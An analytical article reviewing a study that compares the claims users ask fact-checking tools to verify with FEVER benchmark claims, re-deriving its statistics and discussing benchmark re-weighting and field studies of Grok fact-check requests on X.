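| | Normative (a value judgement) | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Verifiability | Direct | 64.3% | 95.5% |
| | Indirect (needs expert inference) | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| | Unverifiable | 21.4% | 3.1% |
| About | An individual | 19.2% | 53.5% |
| | A phenomenon | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| | A group | 15.8% | 4.8% |
| | An organization | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| | An event | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| | A policy | 2.3% | 0.2% |
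| Time | Past | 18.6% | 55.6% |
| | Present | 42.8% | 36.3% |
| | General (timeless) | 29.9% | 7.6% |
| | Future | 8.7% | 0.5% |

FEVER's entries in the table mostly reflect how its claims were written. The writers started from the opening sentences of popular Wikipedia pages, many of which are about actors, musicians, films and athletes. Those sentences tend to record what somebody did, so the writers had little reason to produce predictions or moral judgements.

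Differences this large are not due to chance. Even if each person's claims were all of one kind, so that the study had only 457 independent answers, the users' 16% for lifestyle would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points, far less than the 47-point gap.

Some categories are broader than their names suggest. The lifestyle category also includes conspiracy theories and unverified rumours, because the model was instructed to put speculative claims there. The share of users' claims about entertainment is therefore probably below 16%, and some rumours about politics or health may be missing from those rows. "Phenomenon" covers whatever doesn't fit the other five categories, from planets to abstract ideas. A FEVER claim about a film doesn't clearly fit anywhere else, so the 24% and the 50.5% may cover quite different kinds of claims.

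### Measuring the gap

Ghafouri and colleagues summarized each dimension by averaging the absolute differences between the two columns. Three of their five averages follow from the detailed tables in the paper's appendix, but two do not.

For verifiability, the differences in the three categories are 31.2, 18.3 and 12.9 points, which average 20.8. The paper reports 15.59, which is about what you get by dividing their total, 62.4, by four. For time, the differences in the four categories total 73.9 points and average 18.5, but the paper reports 14.8, which is the total divided by five. A blank extra category in the researchers' data could have caused both errors.

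The correction makes the gap larger, so it doesn't weaken the paper's argument. But even a correct average is a poor way to compare dimensions, because it tends to shrink as the number of categories grows. Total variation distance avoids dividing by the number of categories:

TV = ½ × Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of users' claims in category k, and qₖ is the share of FEVER's. The result is the smallest share of one set that would have to change category for the two distributions to match. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 100 points for distributions with no categories in common. The formula halves the sum because each claim that changes category lowers one share and raises another.

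| Dimension | Average in the paper | Average from its detailed tables | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 15.44 | 15.4 | 54 |
| About | 13.13 | 13.1 | 39 |
| Time | 14.8 | 18.5 | 37 |
| Verifiability | 15.59 | 20.8 | 31 |
| Form | 11.89 | 11.9 | 24 |

FEVER and the participants' claims differ almost equally in verifiability and domain by the paper's averages, but domain is clearly the largest gap by total variation distance. More than half of FEVER's claims would have to change subject to match what the participants asked about. Form is the smallest gap, since most claims in both sets describe something.

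The five distances can't be added together, because one claim can differ in several ways at once. For example, a typical FEVER claim states what a named entertainer did in the past, and another claim can match it in form but differ in everything else. A distance computed over every combination of the five labels would be at least 54 points, and probably more.

### Claims that evidence can't settle

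According to the paper's abstract, roughly one in four requests concerned statements that evidence cannot resolve, but the figure in the table is 21.4%, closer to one in five.

The abstract describes the unverifiable claims as moral judgements, speculative predictions and subjective evaluations, but the paper's other figures suggest that this description leaves out many of them. The model labelled 4.5% of users' claims normative and judged 63% of those unverifiable, which accounts for only 2.8 of the 21.4 points. Another 8.7% of users' claims were about the future. Even if all of these were unverifiable, at least 9.9 points, or nearly half, would come from claims that the model labelled neither normative nor about the future.

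A likely explanation is the prompt's instructions to label conspiracy theories without empirical grounding "unverifiable", and to choose that label over "indirect" in most doubtful cases. One of its examples is a rumour that a politician's name is on a certain list. Published records could at least help to check such a rumour, and many people would expect a fact-checking tool to try. The 21.4% may therefore include many claims that are hard to check but not unverifiable.

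A more obvious fault in the same prompt is that it gives identical examples for "direct" and "indirect" claims, namely that California passed a new minimum wage law and that Texas has 30 million people. Both are direct by the prompt's own definition, so the model had only an abstract description of an indirect claim. Merging the two categories avoids this problem and reduces the total variation distance for verifiability from 31 points to 18. The remaining 18 points come entirely from the difference between 21.4% and 3.1% unverifiable.

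FEVER's 3.1% is separate from the 26% of its claims that Thorne and colleagues count as NEI. Most of those are ordinary factual claims that a source other than Wikipedia might settle. A system could learn to answer NEI when its search finds nothing useful and still be unprepared for the claim that taxing the rich is immoral, because a search will find plenty of relevant text that doesn't settle it.

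### How far to trust the labels

Nobody checked the model's labels by hand, and Ghafouri and colleagues say future work should compare them with labels from experts or crowd workers. Other research suggests that the instructions given to the model are a greater concern than the model itself.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three doctoral students sort texts from 14 political science studies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the students' agreement with each other averaged 0.61. Every model but the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with the students, and GPT-OSS-20B was among the models in that range.

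When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague set of instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Instructions that give the same examples for two categories are clearly worth rewriting in the same way.

Unchecked labels can distort the overall shares. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, asked three models to classify tweets about abortion, of which 67.5% opposed it. One model put the share at 27.9% and the other two at 43.9%. These errors of 24 to 40 points probably overstate the errors to expect here, because all three models were smaller than GPT-OSS-20B and models may avoid taking a strong position on abortion.

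Large gaps are also more reliable than small ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 2,361 hypotheses on data labelled by 18 language models. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models and half were wrong with small ones, but the risk of a wrong conclusion fell as the true differences grew. By that standard, the 47-point gap in lifestyle claims is much more reliable than the 2-point gap in claims about organizations.

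Using the same model for both sets gives some protection too. Take a single label, such as "unverifiable", and suppose that the model's error rates are the same for users' claims as for FEVER's:

observed gap = (s − f) × true gap

Here s is the share of unverifiable claims the model catches, and f is the share of other claims it wrongly calls unverifiable. Since s − f can't be more than 1, these errors make the two sets look more alike than they are. If the model caught 80% of unverifiable claims and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest, a true gap of 24 points would appear as 18.

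The model's error rates may differ between the two sets of claims. FEVER's claims are short, tidy and mostly about named people, while users' claims include rumours that the prompt steers the model towards labelling "unverifiable". The model flagged only 3.1% of FEVER's claims, so it can't have wrongly flagged many of them, but it may have wrongly flagged more of the users' claims. Having people label a few hundred claims from each set, without knowing which set each claim came from, would largely settle whether the error rates differ.

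### Whether people have narrow habits

Another of the paper's main conclusions is that people range widely across topics but keep to a narrow set of claim types. To measure this, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an entropy score for each person:

H = −Σ pₖ × log pₖ

In this formula, pₖ is the share of that person's claims in category k. The score is 0 if all the claims fall into one category and rises as they spread out. The average was 1.00 for domain and 0.50 for form.

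The average entropies for domain and form are not directly comparable, because there are seven domains and only four forms, and 72% of all the claims are descriptive. A fairer test compares each average with the one expected if people had no personal habits. If each person's claims were five random draws from the whole pool, the average entropy would be about 1.21 for domain and 0.58 for form, using natural logarithms. The real averages are both around 15% lower.

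The participants as a group preferred simple descriptive claims. Individuals repeated their own types of claim only slightly more than chance would predict, and about as much as they repeated topics.

### Are users' claims grey areas?

Ghafouri and colleagues also compared veracity scores, which run from 0 (false or unsupported) to 1 (true), with scores near 0.5 meaning that the evidence is mixed or uncertain. Users' claims had a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.38, while FEVER's had a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.47. The researchers conclude that people most often want to check "grey-area" statements, whereas FEVER's claims are clearly true or false.

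A mean near 0.5 is no evidence of this, since a set of claims that is half obviously true and half obviously false also has a mean of 0.5. The standard deviation is more informative. Together with the mean, it fixes the average squared distance of the scores from the midpoint:

average of (score − 0.5)² = SD² + (mean − 0.5)²

For users' claims, the average squared distance of the scores from 0.5 is 0.38² + 0.08², or about 0.151. The squared distance is at most 0.25 for any score, and at most 0.01 for a score between 0.4 and 0.6. If a share q of the scores lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the average can't be more than 0.25 × (1 − q) + 0.01 × q. Since the average is about 0.151, at most about 41% of the scores can lie in that range.

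At most 41% of users' claims can therefore have scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Widening the grey area to 0.3–0.7 raises the limit only to 47%. The true share could be far lower, because a set with half its scores at 0.20 and half at 0.96 would have the same mean and standard deviation but no scores in either range. Publishing a histogram of the scores would show the true share.

The same calculation for FEVER gives a limit of about 6%, so its scores really are more polarized. This is odd because FEVER's annotators found too little information to settle a quarter of its claims, and those claims should score in the middle if uncertain evidence earns a score near 0.5. Web searches may have settled many of them, or the claims may have scored close to 0 as "unsupported", in which case the score doesn't distinguish uncertain claims from false ones.

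FEVER's mean of 0.38 is also hard to explain. If supported claims score 1 and all others score 0, the mean should equal the share of supported claims, which is 50% in the whole dataset, 55% in the training set and 33% in the balanced test sets. The paper doesn't say which part of FEVER the sample came from or how its claims were scored.

That omission matters because Veracity's language model scored the users' claims. If the researchers scored FEVER's claims by converting the annotators' labels to zeros and ones, the FEVER scores would be more extreme regardless of how clear the claims were. The users' mean is also slightly off, since the category averages imply about 0.56 instead of 0.58. The comparison of scores is the weakest part of the study, and the conclusion about grey areas doesn't follow from it.

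### A gap in inputs

The study did not measure any system's accuracy on either set of claims. The veracity scores for users' claims are the tool's own verdicts, which nobody compared with the truth, so they can't be used to measure accuracy. The results show that users' claims differ from FEVER's, but not that systems do worse on users' claims.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may partly explain why fact-checking systems generalize poorly once they are in use. They could be right if those systems are worse at the kinds of claim that users submit more often. But training on FEVER can still help with subjects it rarely covers. Only 3% of its claims are about science and technology, yet Pan and colleagues found that training on it helped with SciFact's scientific claims.

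The paper's warning that models are optimized for the wrong claims applies to models trained mainly on FEVER. Most people now ask general chatbots, whose training material is far broader. For chatbots, it matters more whether a FEVER score measures what users need to know.

A FEVER score can't show how well a system handles some kinds of claim. If FEVER's test set resembles the sample, almost none of its 9,999 claims are value judgements, so a system could mishandle all of them without visibly changing its score. About 140 are causal claims. About 170 are on health and medicine, which is enough to estimate a system's accuracy on that subject to within about six points.

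To measure the effect on performance, people would have to label a sample of the users' claims as supported, refuted or neither, using evidence from the web, and then run the same system on those claims and on FEVER's. Comparing accuracy on claims of the same type, such as those about health, would show how much of any gap comes from the different mix of claim types and how much comes from differences between users' claims and FEVER's within each type.

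## A calculation: how much a different mix of claims can move a score

The shares that Ghafouri and colleagues published are enough to estimate how far the mix alone could move a score, given a system's accuracy on each type of claim. Nobody has measured those accuracies, so the ones in this example are invented for illustration:

| Type of claim | Share of FEVER | Share of users' claims | Invented accuracy |
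|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (records or observation can settle it) | 95.5% | 64.3% | 95% |
| Indirect (needs expert inference) | 1.4% | 14.3% | 80% |
| Unverifiable | 3.1% | 21.4% | 40% |

The score is the sum of each claim type's share multiplied by the system's accuracy on that type. On FEVER's mix that is 0.955 × 95 + 0.014 × 80 + 0.031 × 40, or 93.1%. On the users' mix it is 81.1%. The score drops 12 points even though the system's accuracy on each type is the same. About ten of those points come from the extra unverifiable claims and two from the extra indirect ones.

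In practice, accuracy within each type may change too. The full difference between the score in use and the score on the test is:

difference = Σ (uₖ − fₖ) × aₖ + Σ uₖ × (bₖ − aₖ)

Here uₖ is type k's share of users' claims, fₖ is its share of FEVER's claims, aₖ is accuracy on that type in FEVER, and bₖ is accuracy on it in use. The first sum is the composition effect and the second is the within-type effect. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) describes how social scientists use this split, called a Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to explain why two populations have different averages. Machine learning researchers often call the two parts covariate shift and outcome shift, as in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025).

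If the users' direct claims are harder than FEVER's, so that accuracy on them is 85% instead of 95%, this within-type effect lowers the score by another 0.643 × 10, or 6.4 points, to 74.7%.

The split depends on which change comes first. If the accuracies change before the mix, the same 18.4-point drop divides into about 9.5 points for the within-type effect and about 9 for composition. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with this by comparing accuracies on a mix of inputs common to both settings. Its example is a model that is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland.

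The division between within-type and composition effects also depends on how finely claims are sorted. FEVER's direct claims are mostly about entertainers and athletes, while many of the users' direct claims are about science and government. If a system is worse at checking claims about government, the lower score counts as a within-type effect when the only types are direct, indirect and unverifiable, but as a composition effect when claims are also sorted by subject.

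### The most that the mix can do

The composition effect has an upper limit:

size of composition effect ≤ total variation distance × (highest accuracy − lowest accuracy)

The distance for verifiability is 31.2%, the share of claims that would have to change type for the two mixes to match. Each change can lower the system's expected score on that claim by at most 55 points, the difference between its best and worst types in the example. The overall score can therefore fall by at most 0.312 × 55, or about 17 points. The actual drop is smaller because some of the claims change only from direct to indirect, a type the system handles fairly well.

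The composition effect is zero if the system is equally accurate on every type of claim, however much the mixes differ. A large difference in subject matter is therefore weak evidence of a large difference in scores. The distance between the two mixes of subjects is 54%, but if accuracy varied by only ten points across subjects, the different mix could move the score by at most 5.4 points.

Errors in the shares also affect the result. The prompt Ghafouri and colleagues used probably caused many checkable rumours to be labelled unverifiable. If half of the users' unverifiable claims were actually direct, the composition effect in the example would be about six points instead of 12.

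### When the better model comes second

A different mix can also change which of two models looks better. These accuracies are invented too:

| Model | Direct | Indirect | Unverifiable | Score on FEVER's mix | Score on users' mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 70% | 20% | 93.3% | 76.0% |
| B | 92% | 80% | 70% | 91.2% | 85.6% |

Model A scores two points higher than Model B on FEVER's mix of claims and almost ten points lower on the users' mix. A small change in the mix is enough to reverse the ranking, since the models tie when about 6% of claims are unverifiable and 4% are indirect. A reversal is possible only if each model is better on at least one of the three types of claim, because a model that was better on all three would win on any mix.

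Rankings on real benchmarks can be this sensitive to the mix of questions. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) changed how much each question counted on four benchmarks. Scores changed by as much as 10%, and some models shifted by as many as five places in rankings of at most 14 models. The weights came from groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, so the study doesn't show how a realistic mix would change the rankings.

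*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) examined 19 benchmarks and found that models performed much more evenly across subdomains on some than on others. It recommends publishing a measure of evenness beside the average. Publishing the accuracy for each type of claim would be even more useful, because readers could then calculate a score for the mix of claims they expect.

### Correcting a score by re-weighting

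A developer who knows the users' mix can adjust a FEVER score without collecting new claims. The developer weights each FEVER claim by uₖ / fₖ, which is 0.67 for direct claims, 10.2 for indirect ones and 6.9 for unverifiable ones. With the invented accuracies, the weighted average is 81.1%, which is the score on the users' mix.

This calculation works only if accuracy on each type of claim is the same in use as in the test. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) makes the same assumption in its method for "deployment-weighted scores", which lets the mix of inputs change but keeps the results for each kind of input fixed.

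Re-weighting also makes the score less precise, because a few claims end up counting for a lot. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses to monitor the stability of weighted scores:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Here wᵢ is the weight of claim i. For the 2,500 FEVER claims that Ghafouri and colleagues classified, the result is about 740. Only about 35 of those claims are indirect and 78 unverifiable, so one mistake on an indirect claim moves the weighted score by 0.4 points, ten times as much as it moves the unweighted score. In the example, the margin of error grows from about one point to three. Classifying more of FEVER's claims would solve this problem.

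Re-weighting wouldn't help with types of claim that FEVER lacks. Value judgements make up 4.5% of the users' claims but 0.0% of the FEVER sample, or at most one claim. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) re-weights one benchmark to predict scores on another, and requires the first to cover everything in the second. It treats extreme weights as a warning and suggests adding more varied questions or testing the unusual ones directly. Until someone does that for value judgements, 4.5 points of a system's score on the users' mix are unknown.

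Reweighting the types of claims cannot correct an effect that occurs within a type, such as the drop that Pavlíček and colleagues measured when they checked the same claims against full collections of evidence.

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found a similar problem when they tested two leading systems from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition on other datasets. On AVeriTeC, AIC CTU scored 54% and SANCTUARY 22%. On ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media, AIC CTU scored zero and SANCTUARY 46%. The researchers think AIC CTU's search method didn't work on ClimateCheck's 394,000 scientific abstracts. If so, no weighting of the AVeriTeC claims could have predicted the reversal in the systems' ranking.

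### Whether accuracy really varies by type

The invented accuracies assume that plain factual claims are the easiest. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, found the opposite when they gave five models 61,514 claims from professional fact-checks in 30 languages. The models had no web search and had to answer "true", "false" or "no verdict":

| Model | Claims stated as facts | Claims expressed as opinions |
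|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.0% | 57.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43.2% | 60.9% |

If the same pattern held for users' requests, a mix with more opinions would raise a model's score. But "opinion" describes only how a claim sounds, and evidence can refute some of the claims in that group, such as the claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and therefore came from a laboratory. Every claim already had a fact-checker's verdict, so the study provides little evidence about pure value judgements.

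Saju and colleagues suggest that the models judge claims partly by tone and plausibility, and these cues may be more revealing when a claim sounds like an opinion. The balance of true and false claims could also matter, since a model that tends to answer "false" will score higher on the group with more false claims. All five models are now old, and a system with web search might show a different pattern.

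The error rate also varied by subject. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 37.1% of claims about the economy and environment and 21.9% of those about health. Both subjects are more common among users' claims than in FEVER, so their effects on the score would partly cancel out. If accuracy varied by the same 15 points across the seven subjects in the user study, the different mix of subjects could move the score by at most eight points.

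*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) says that numerical claims are still harder for language models to verify than other claims, but Saju and colleagues found that numbers alone made no significant difference to GPT-3.5's error rate. Even if a system were 30 points worse on statistical claims, the larger share of these claims among users' claims would lower its score by less than three points.

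In the 2024 AVeriTeC competition, the form of a claim mattered much less than the verdict. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report these scores for the winning system:

| Form of claim | Score | Correct verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 64% | Refuted | 73% |
| Event or property | 64% | Supported | 64% |
| Causal | 64% | Conflicting evidence | 19% |
| Numerical | 58% | Not enough evidence | 12% |
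| Somebody's position | 58% | | |

This system's score could change a great deal with the mix of verdicts, but hardly at all with the mix of forms. On a test with equal numbers of supported, refuted and "not enough evidence" claims, like FEVER's, the system would have scored about 50% instead of 63%.

The ranking of claim forms by difficulty isn't stable either. Claims about somebody's position were the hardest on average in 2024 and the easiest in 2025, though the organisers changed how they scored evidence in between.

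Newer models still do poorly on unsettled claims, those without enough evidence for a verdict either way. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) describes a competition to check claims that came with pictures. A system built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 63% on supported claims and 5% on unsettled ones, while one built on GPT-5.1 scored 51% and 14%. The test had few unsettled claims. The scores also understate how often the verdict alone was right, because systems had to recover enough of the annotators' evidence as well.

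Part of the weakness may come from the tests. Most of AVeriTeC's claims are refuted, and many teams in 2024 ignored the rarer labels. One team stopped its model from using them because the model chose them too often. A test with more unsettled claims would have given these teams a reason to build different systems. The accuracies in a calculation like this one therefore partly reflect the mix of claims that developers were aiming at, and are not fixed properties of a model.

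### What a right answer to an unverifiable claim would be

An accuracy of 40% on unverifiable claims is meaningful only if there is a rule for marking the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues' category covers several kinds of claim that need different answers. A good answer to the claim that taxing the rich is immoral would say that this is a moral question and perhaps give some facts about taxes. For a claim that a politician will run for president in 2028, a tool could report what the politician has said and say that nobody knows yet. For a baseless rumour, it would be more useful to say that no reliable source supports it.

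Some evaluations put very different cases under one label. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), a model checks each claim in a chatbot's response and labels it "not verifiable" if it needs more context or outside knowledge, or if it is a matter of opinion. A claim that can't be checked because a document is missing therefore gets the same label as a claim about a moral disagreement.

The tool in the user study had no such label, and unverifiable claims scored 0.40 out of 1 on average. Someone who sees 40% beside a moral claim could reasonably take it to mean "probably false". Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that tools show users when evidence can't settle a claim.

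The marking rule affects the score much more on the users' mix than on FEVER's. If a more lenient rule raised the example system's accuracy on unverifiable claims from 40% to 70%, its score would rise by 6.4 points on the users' mix and by 0.9 points on FEVER's.

The treatment of missing verdicts can reverse a ranking. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy in Saju and colleagues' study, at 73%, but that figure excludes the 43% of claims on which it gave no verdict. If missing verdicts count as wrong, GPT-4o was right on 42% of all the claims and GPT-3.5 on 58%. This scoring is harsh on a model without web search, since declining to answer may be better than guessing.

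A system can also be too cautious. With the small stores of evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues' system answered NEI to 34 claims that the annotators had marked as settled, even though it had all the annotated evidence for 33 of them. The model abstained on 15 of those 33, and the system's rules overturned its verdict on the other 18.

Whether extra caution is worthwhile depends on the mix of claims. Suppose it makes a system 20 points more accurate on unverifiable claims and two points less accurate on direct ones. The system's score would rise by three points on the users' mix but fall by 1.3 on FEVER's, so a developer who relied on FEVER would reject a change that helped users.

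## Field studies of fact-check requests on X

In March 2025, the social network X began letting people ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, about any post by replying with a message such as "@grok is this true?" When Grok answers, its reply is public and usually appears within about a minute. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a similar account. These exchanges show what people want checked when no researcher is paying them to come up with claims.

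Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected English-language fact-checking requests to both accounts from February to September 2025. Their count has changed between versions of the paper, probably because the rules for what counts as a request changed. Indicator's *Grok is this true*, an article about an early version, puts the number at almost 1.4 million. The February 2026 version gives 1,671,841, and the September 2026 version gives 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren, in *Fact-check?*

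### How much of the traffic is fact-checking

People use Grok for much besides fact-checking. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and had a language model label the purpose of each. Requests to verify something made up 17.8%, compared with 36.6% for general requests for information. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild* (2026), sampled 41,735 exchanges from August to November 2025 and put fact-checking at 21.7%. Renault and colleagues found a lower share, 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

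Different definitions of a fact-check request probably explain much of this variation. Bobek and colleagues count "Who is in this picture?" as a request for information, although the person asking may suspect that the caption is wrong. The studies also cover different languages. Renault and colleagues counted only requests in English, which accounts for about half of the messages to Grok.

Many people get no answer. Mei and colleagues found that Grok replied to about 62% of the messages that asked for a reply. An ordinary benchmark can't detect this problem because it submits every question to the model and collects an answer.

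### What "this" refers to

FEVER's claims make sense on their own, but when a user replies to a post on X with "is this true?", Grok has to work out what "this" refers to before checking it. The post may contain several claims, a joke, or a video with a misleading caption.

About 80% of the messages that Bobek and colleagues sampled were replies within existing conversations, and that context is often essential to understanding them. When Mei and colleagues had a language model classify exchanges, it labelled many of them "other" because the user's instruction was too vague, but the researchers could classify the same exchanges by reading the whole conversation on X. A FEVER score doesn't measure how well a model interprets a request from its context, because an annotator has already turned the material into a single clear claim.

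Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of replies to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained "is this true", "is this correct", "fact-check this" or "factcheck this". Of the requests that Grok answered, 89.8% were about whether a stated fact was true, 4.6% about whether someone had really said something, and 5% about whether a picture or video was authentic.

The share of requests about pictures and video is probably an underestimate, because the search missed people who asked "is this real?" or "is this AI?", which are natural questions about a suspicious photograph. Even at 5%, a dataset the size of Renault and colleagues' would contain tens of thousands of such requests, while FEVER contains only text.

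Some requests aren't sincere. For instance, someone may write "is this true?" under an obvious joke, or to mock the person who posted it. Wack and Warren had a language model judge each request, and it coded 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Renault and colleagues excluded roughly 5% of answers as humorous, and Bobek and colleagues classed 9.9% of all messages as humour, though these shares measure different things. Any test built from requests on X needs a rule for insincere ones, because a literal fact-check of a joke may be accurate and still be a poor answer.

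### Asking before anyone has checked

People on X often ask about a post before a correction exists. Wack and Warren compared the requests with X's volunteer-written Community Notes. Of the questioned posts that eventually displayed a note, only 5.7% did so before the first request to Grok. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after that request, while Grok's median reply took 59 seconds.

A system that checks the same post a week later can look up the correction. The Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center likewise warns that models could do worse on breaking news than they did on PolitiFact's claims, most of which predated the test.

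FEVER is even further from these conditions because its evidence never changes and its annotators flagged claims about deaths and recent disasters, which people are especially likely to question during a crisis.

### The subjects change from group to group and week to week

Renault and colleagues found that the requests mostly concern politics, economics and current events. Wack and Warren's newer sample gives a similar picture. They sorted posts by keywords and could assign a subject to 17,188 of the 29,294 posts in their main sample. These are the shares of the posts with a subject, together with how often Grok called a post true when it gave a true or false verdict:

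| Subject | Share of posts | Grok's verdict was "true" |
|---|---|---|
| War and geopolitics | 26.4% | 50.8% |
| Politics and government | 25.5% | 52.0% |
| Economy and business | 13.5% | 57.7% |
| Crime, law and safety | 9.4% | 53.2% |
| Sports | 6.5% | 55.0% |
| Technology and AI | 6.3% | 55.5% |
| Health and medicine | 4.2% | 49.6% |
| Religion and identity | 3.9% | 49.4% |
| Entertainment and culture | 2.6% | 50.2% |
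| Science, climate and environment | 1.9% | 58.3% |

The keyword method is crude. Any post containing "million" gets a point for economics, and ties go to whichever subject is listed first, which favours war. It also assigned no subject to 41% of the posts. But these errors are unlikely to hide a FEVER-like concentration on entertainment.

The recruited participants asked much more about health and science than users on X did, perhaps because the participants had to recall doubtful claims instead of reacting to a new post. Neither group is representative of everyone who might use a fact-checking tool.

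Renault and colleagues found that people on X who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republican than Democratic, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to question posts by Republicans. Because Grok's and Perplexity's users differ politically, a test that matched the requests to Grok might be a poor match for those to Perplexity, even though both sets come from X.

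The news also changes what users ask about. Bobek and colleagues found that 9.5% of Grok exchanges between March and May 2025 were linked to war. DFRLab, which investigates online disinformation, reported in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* that about 130,000 of the roughly 450,000 posts Grok published over four days in June, or 29%, concerned that conflict. The studies classified posts differently, so the exact increase is uncertain, but a test that matched users' requests in May would probably have been out of date by mid-June.

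Real requests therefore follow several distributions. A developer re-weighting a benchmark has to choose one, and the best choice depends on which product the score is meant to describe.

A test's score also depends on whether the developer counts posts or requests. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* recommends looking at the posts that attract the most requests because they are likely to contain viral misinformation or newsworthy claims. A few such posts can have a large effect on the score if every request counts, whereas counting each post once better reflects the variety of claims but not what the typical user sees.

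### How many of the questioned posts are true

A post may be accurate even when a user asks whether it is true. Wack and Warren studied 19,042 questioned posts that Grok had judged either true or false. Grok had judged 51.4% of them true. The study excluded replies, because Community Notes rarely cover them, and posts that were no longer online. If people delete false posts more often than true ones, the real share of true posts could be lower.

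These are Grok's verdicts, not established facts. To check them, Wack and Warren gave a sample of posts to a Perplexity model with web search. Among the posts it could settle, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8% of its false ones. They then estimated what the share would be if Perplexity were right every time:

estimated share = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here p is the share of verdicts that are "true", a is the share of "true" verdicts that Perplexity confirmed, and b is the share of "false" verdicts it confirmed. If each request is counted separately, p is 46.9% rather than 51.4%, because posts that Grok called false attracted more requests. The estimate is then 0.469 × 0.842 + 0.531 × 0.202, or 50.2%.

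The estimate stays close to half even though Perplexity rejected nearly one verdict in five. Mistakes in opposite directions largely cancel out, so the overall share can be about right even if Grok is often wrong about individual posts. The check is also limited because two models that read the same false reports may make the same mistake.

Of all the posts that Grok answered, it rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and it declined to give a verdict on the other 2.1%. The mixed share is the least certain of these figures. In a sample of 100 replies, the language model that sorted the verdicts labelled 21 as mixed, while one human reader labelled 14 as mixed and another labelled 19.

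Unlike FEVER's "not enough information" (NEI), a mixed verdict often seems to mean that a post is broadly right but wrong about a detail or misleading in its emphasis. When Wack and Warren asked Perplexity to ignore such flaws and judge only the main claim, it rated 100 of 167 posts with mixed verdicts as accurate. FEVER's single-fact claims give a system little practice at separating a post's main point from its mistakes.

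If about half of the questioned posts are true, collections of professional fact-checks are a poor guide to what people doubt. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". Community Notes have a similar limitation. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts displayed a note, including 7.0% of those that Grok called false and 1.6% of those it called true. A dataset built from displayed notes would therefore leave out most of the posts people ask about, especially true ones.

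On this measure, FEVER's balanced test set is closer to users' requests than the professional archives are, but this is a coincidence, and the balance doesn't make FEVER's claims more realistic.

Grok gives less evidence than the FEVER score would require. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence. If only verdicts with identifiable evidence earned credit, Grok could not score much above 30%, however accurate its verdicts were.

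### Checks during breaking news

Several organisations have tested chatbots on fast-moving news, and their findings depend heavily on how they chose the cases. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began questioning Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims it was already investigating. Its reporters wrote neutral questions that a reader might ask and put them to the models just before publishing each article.

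In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before it published its articles and six afterwards. Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concerned pictures or video. For example, most of the models described a fake image of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, and Grok misidentified a fire in Glasgow as a missile attack on Tel Aviv.

The list is useful for finding weaknesses that FEVER can't reveal, but it doesn't give an error rate because Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked. Thirty-nine errors would be alarming in 60 questions but a good result in 2,000. Some entries also cover wrong answers from several models.

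The second round of questions showed how much the answers depend on published fact-checks. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right after Full Fact's article appeared. But a new article didn't always help. Grok dropped a false quotation from the New York mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and then claimed he wasn't the mayor.

DFRLab examined Grok's answers about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, which received more than 6.8 million views on X in June 2025. Users asked Grok about the video 353 times, and it answered 312 times. Some answers confirmed the destruction and others denied it, sometimes within the same minute. Grok also placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and described writing that wasn't in the video.

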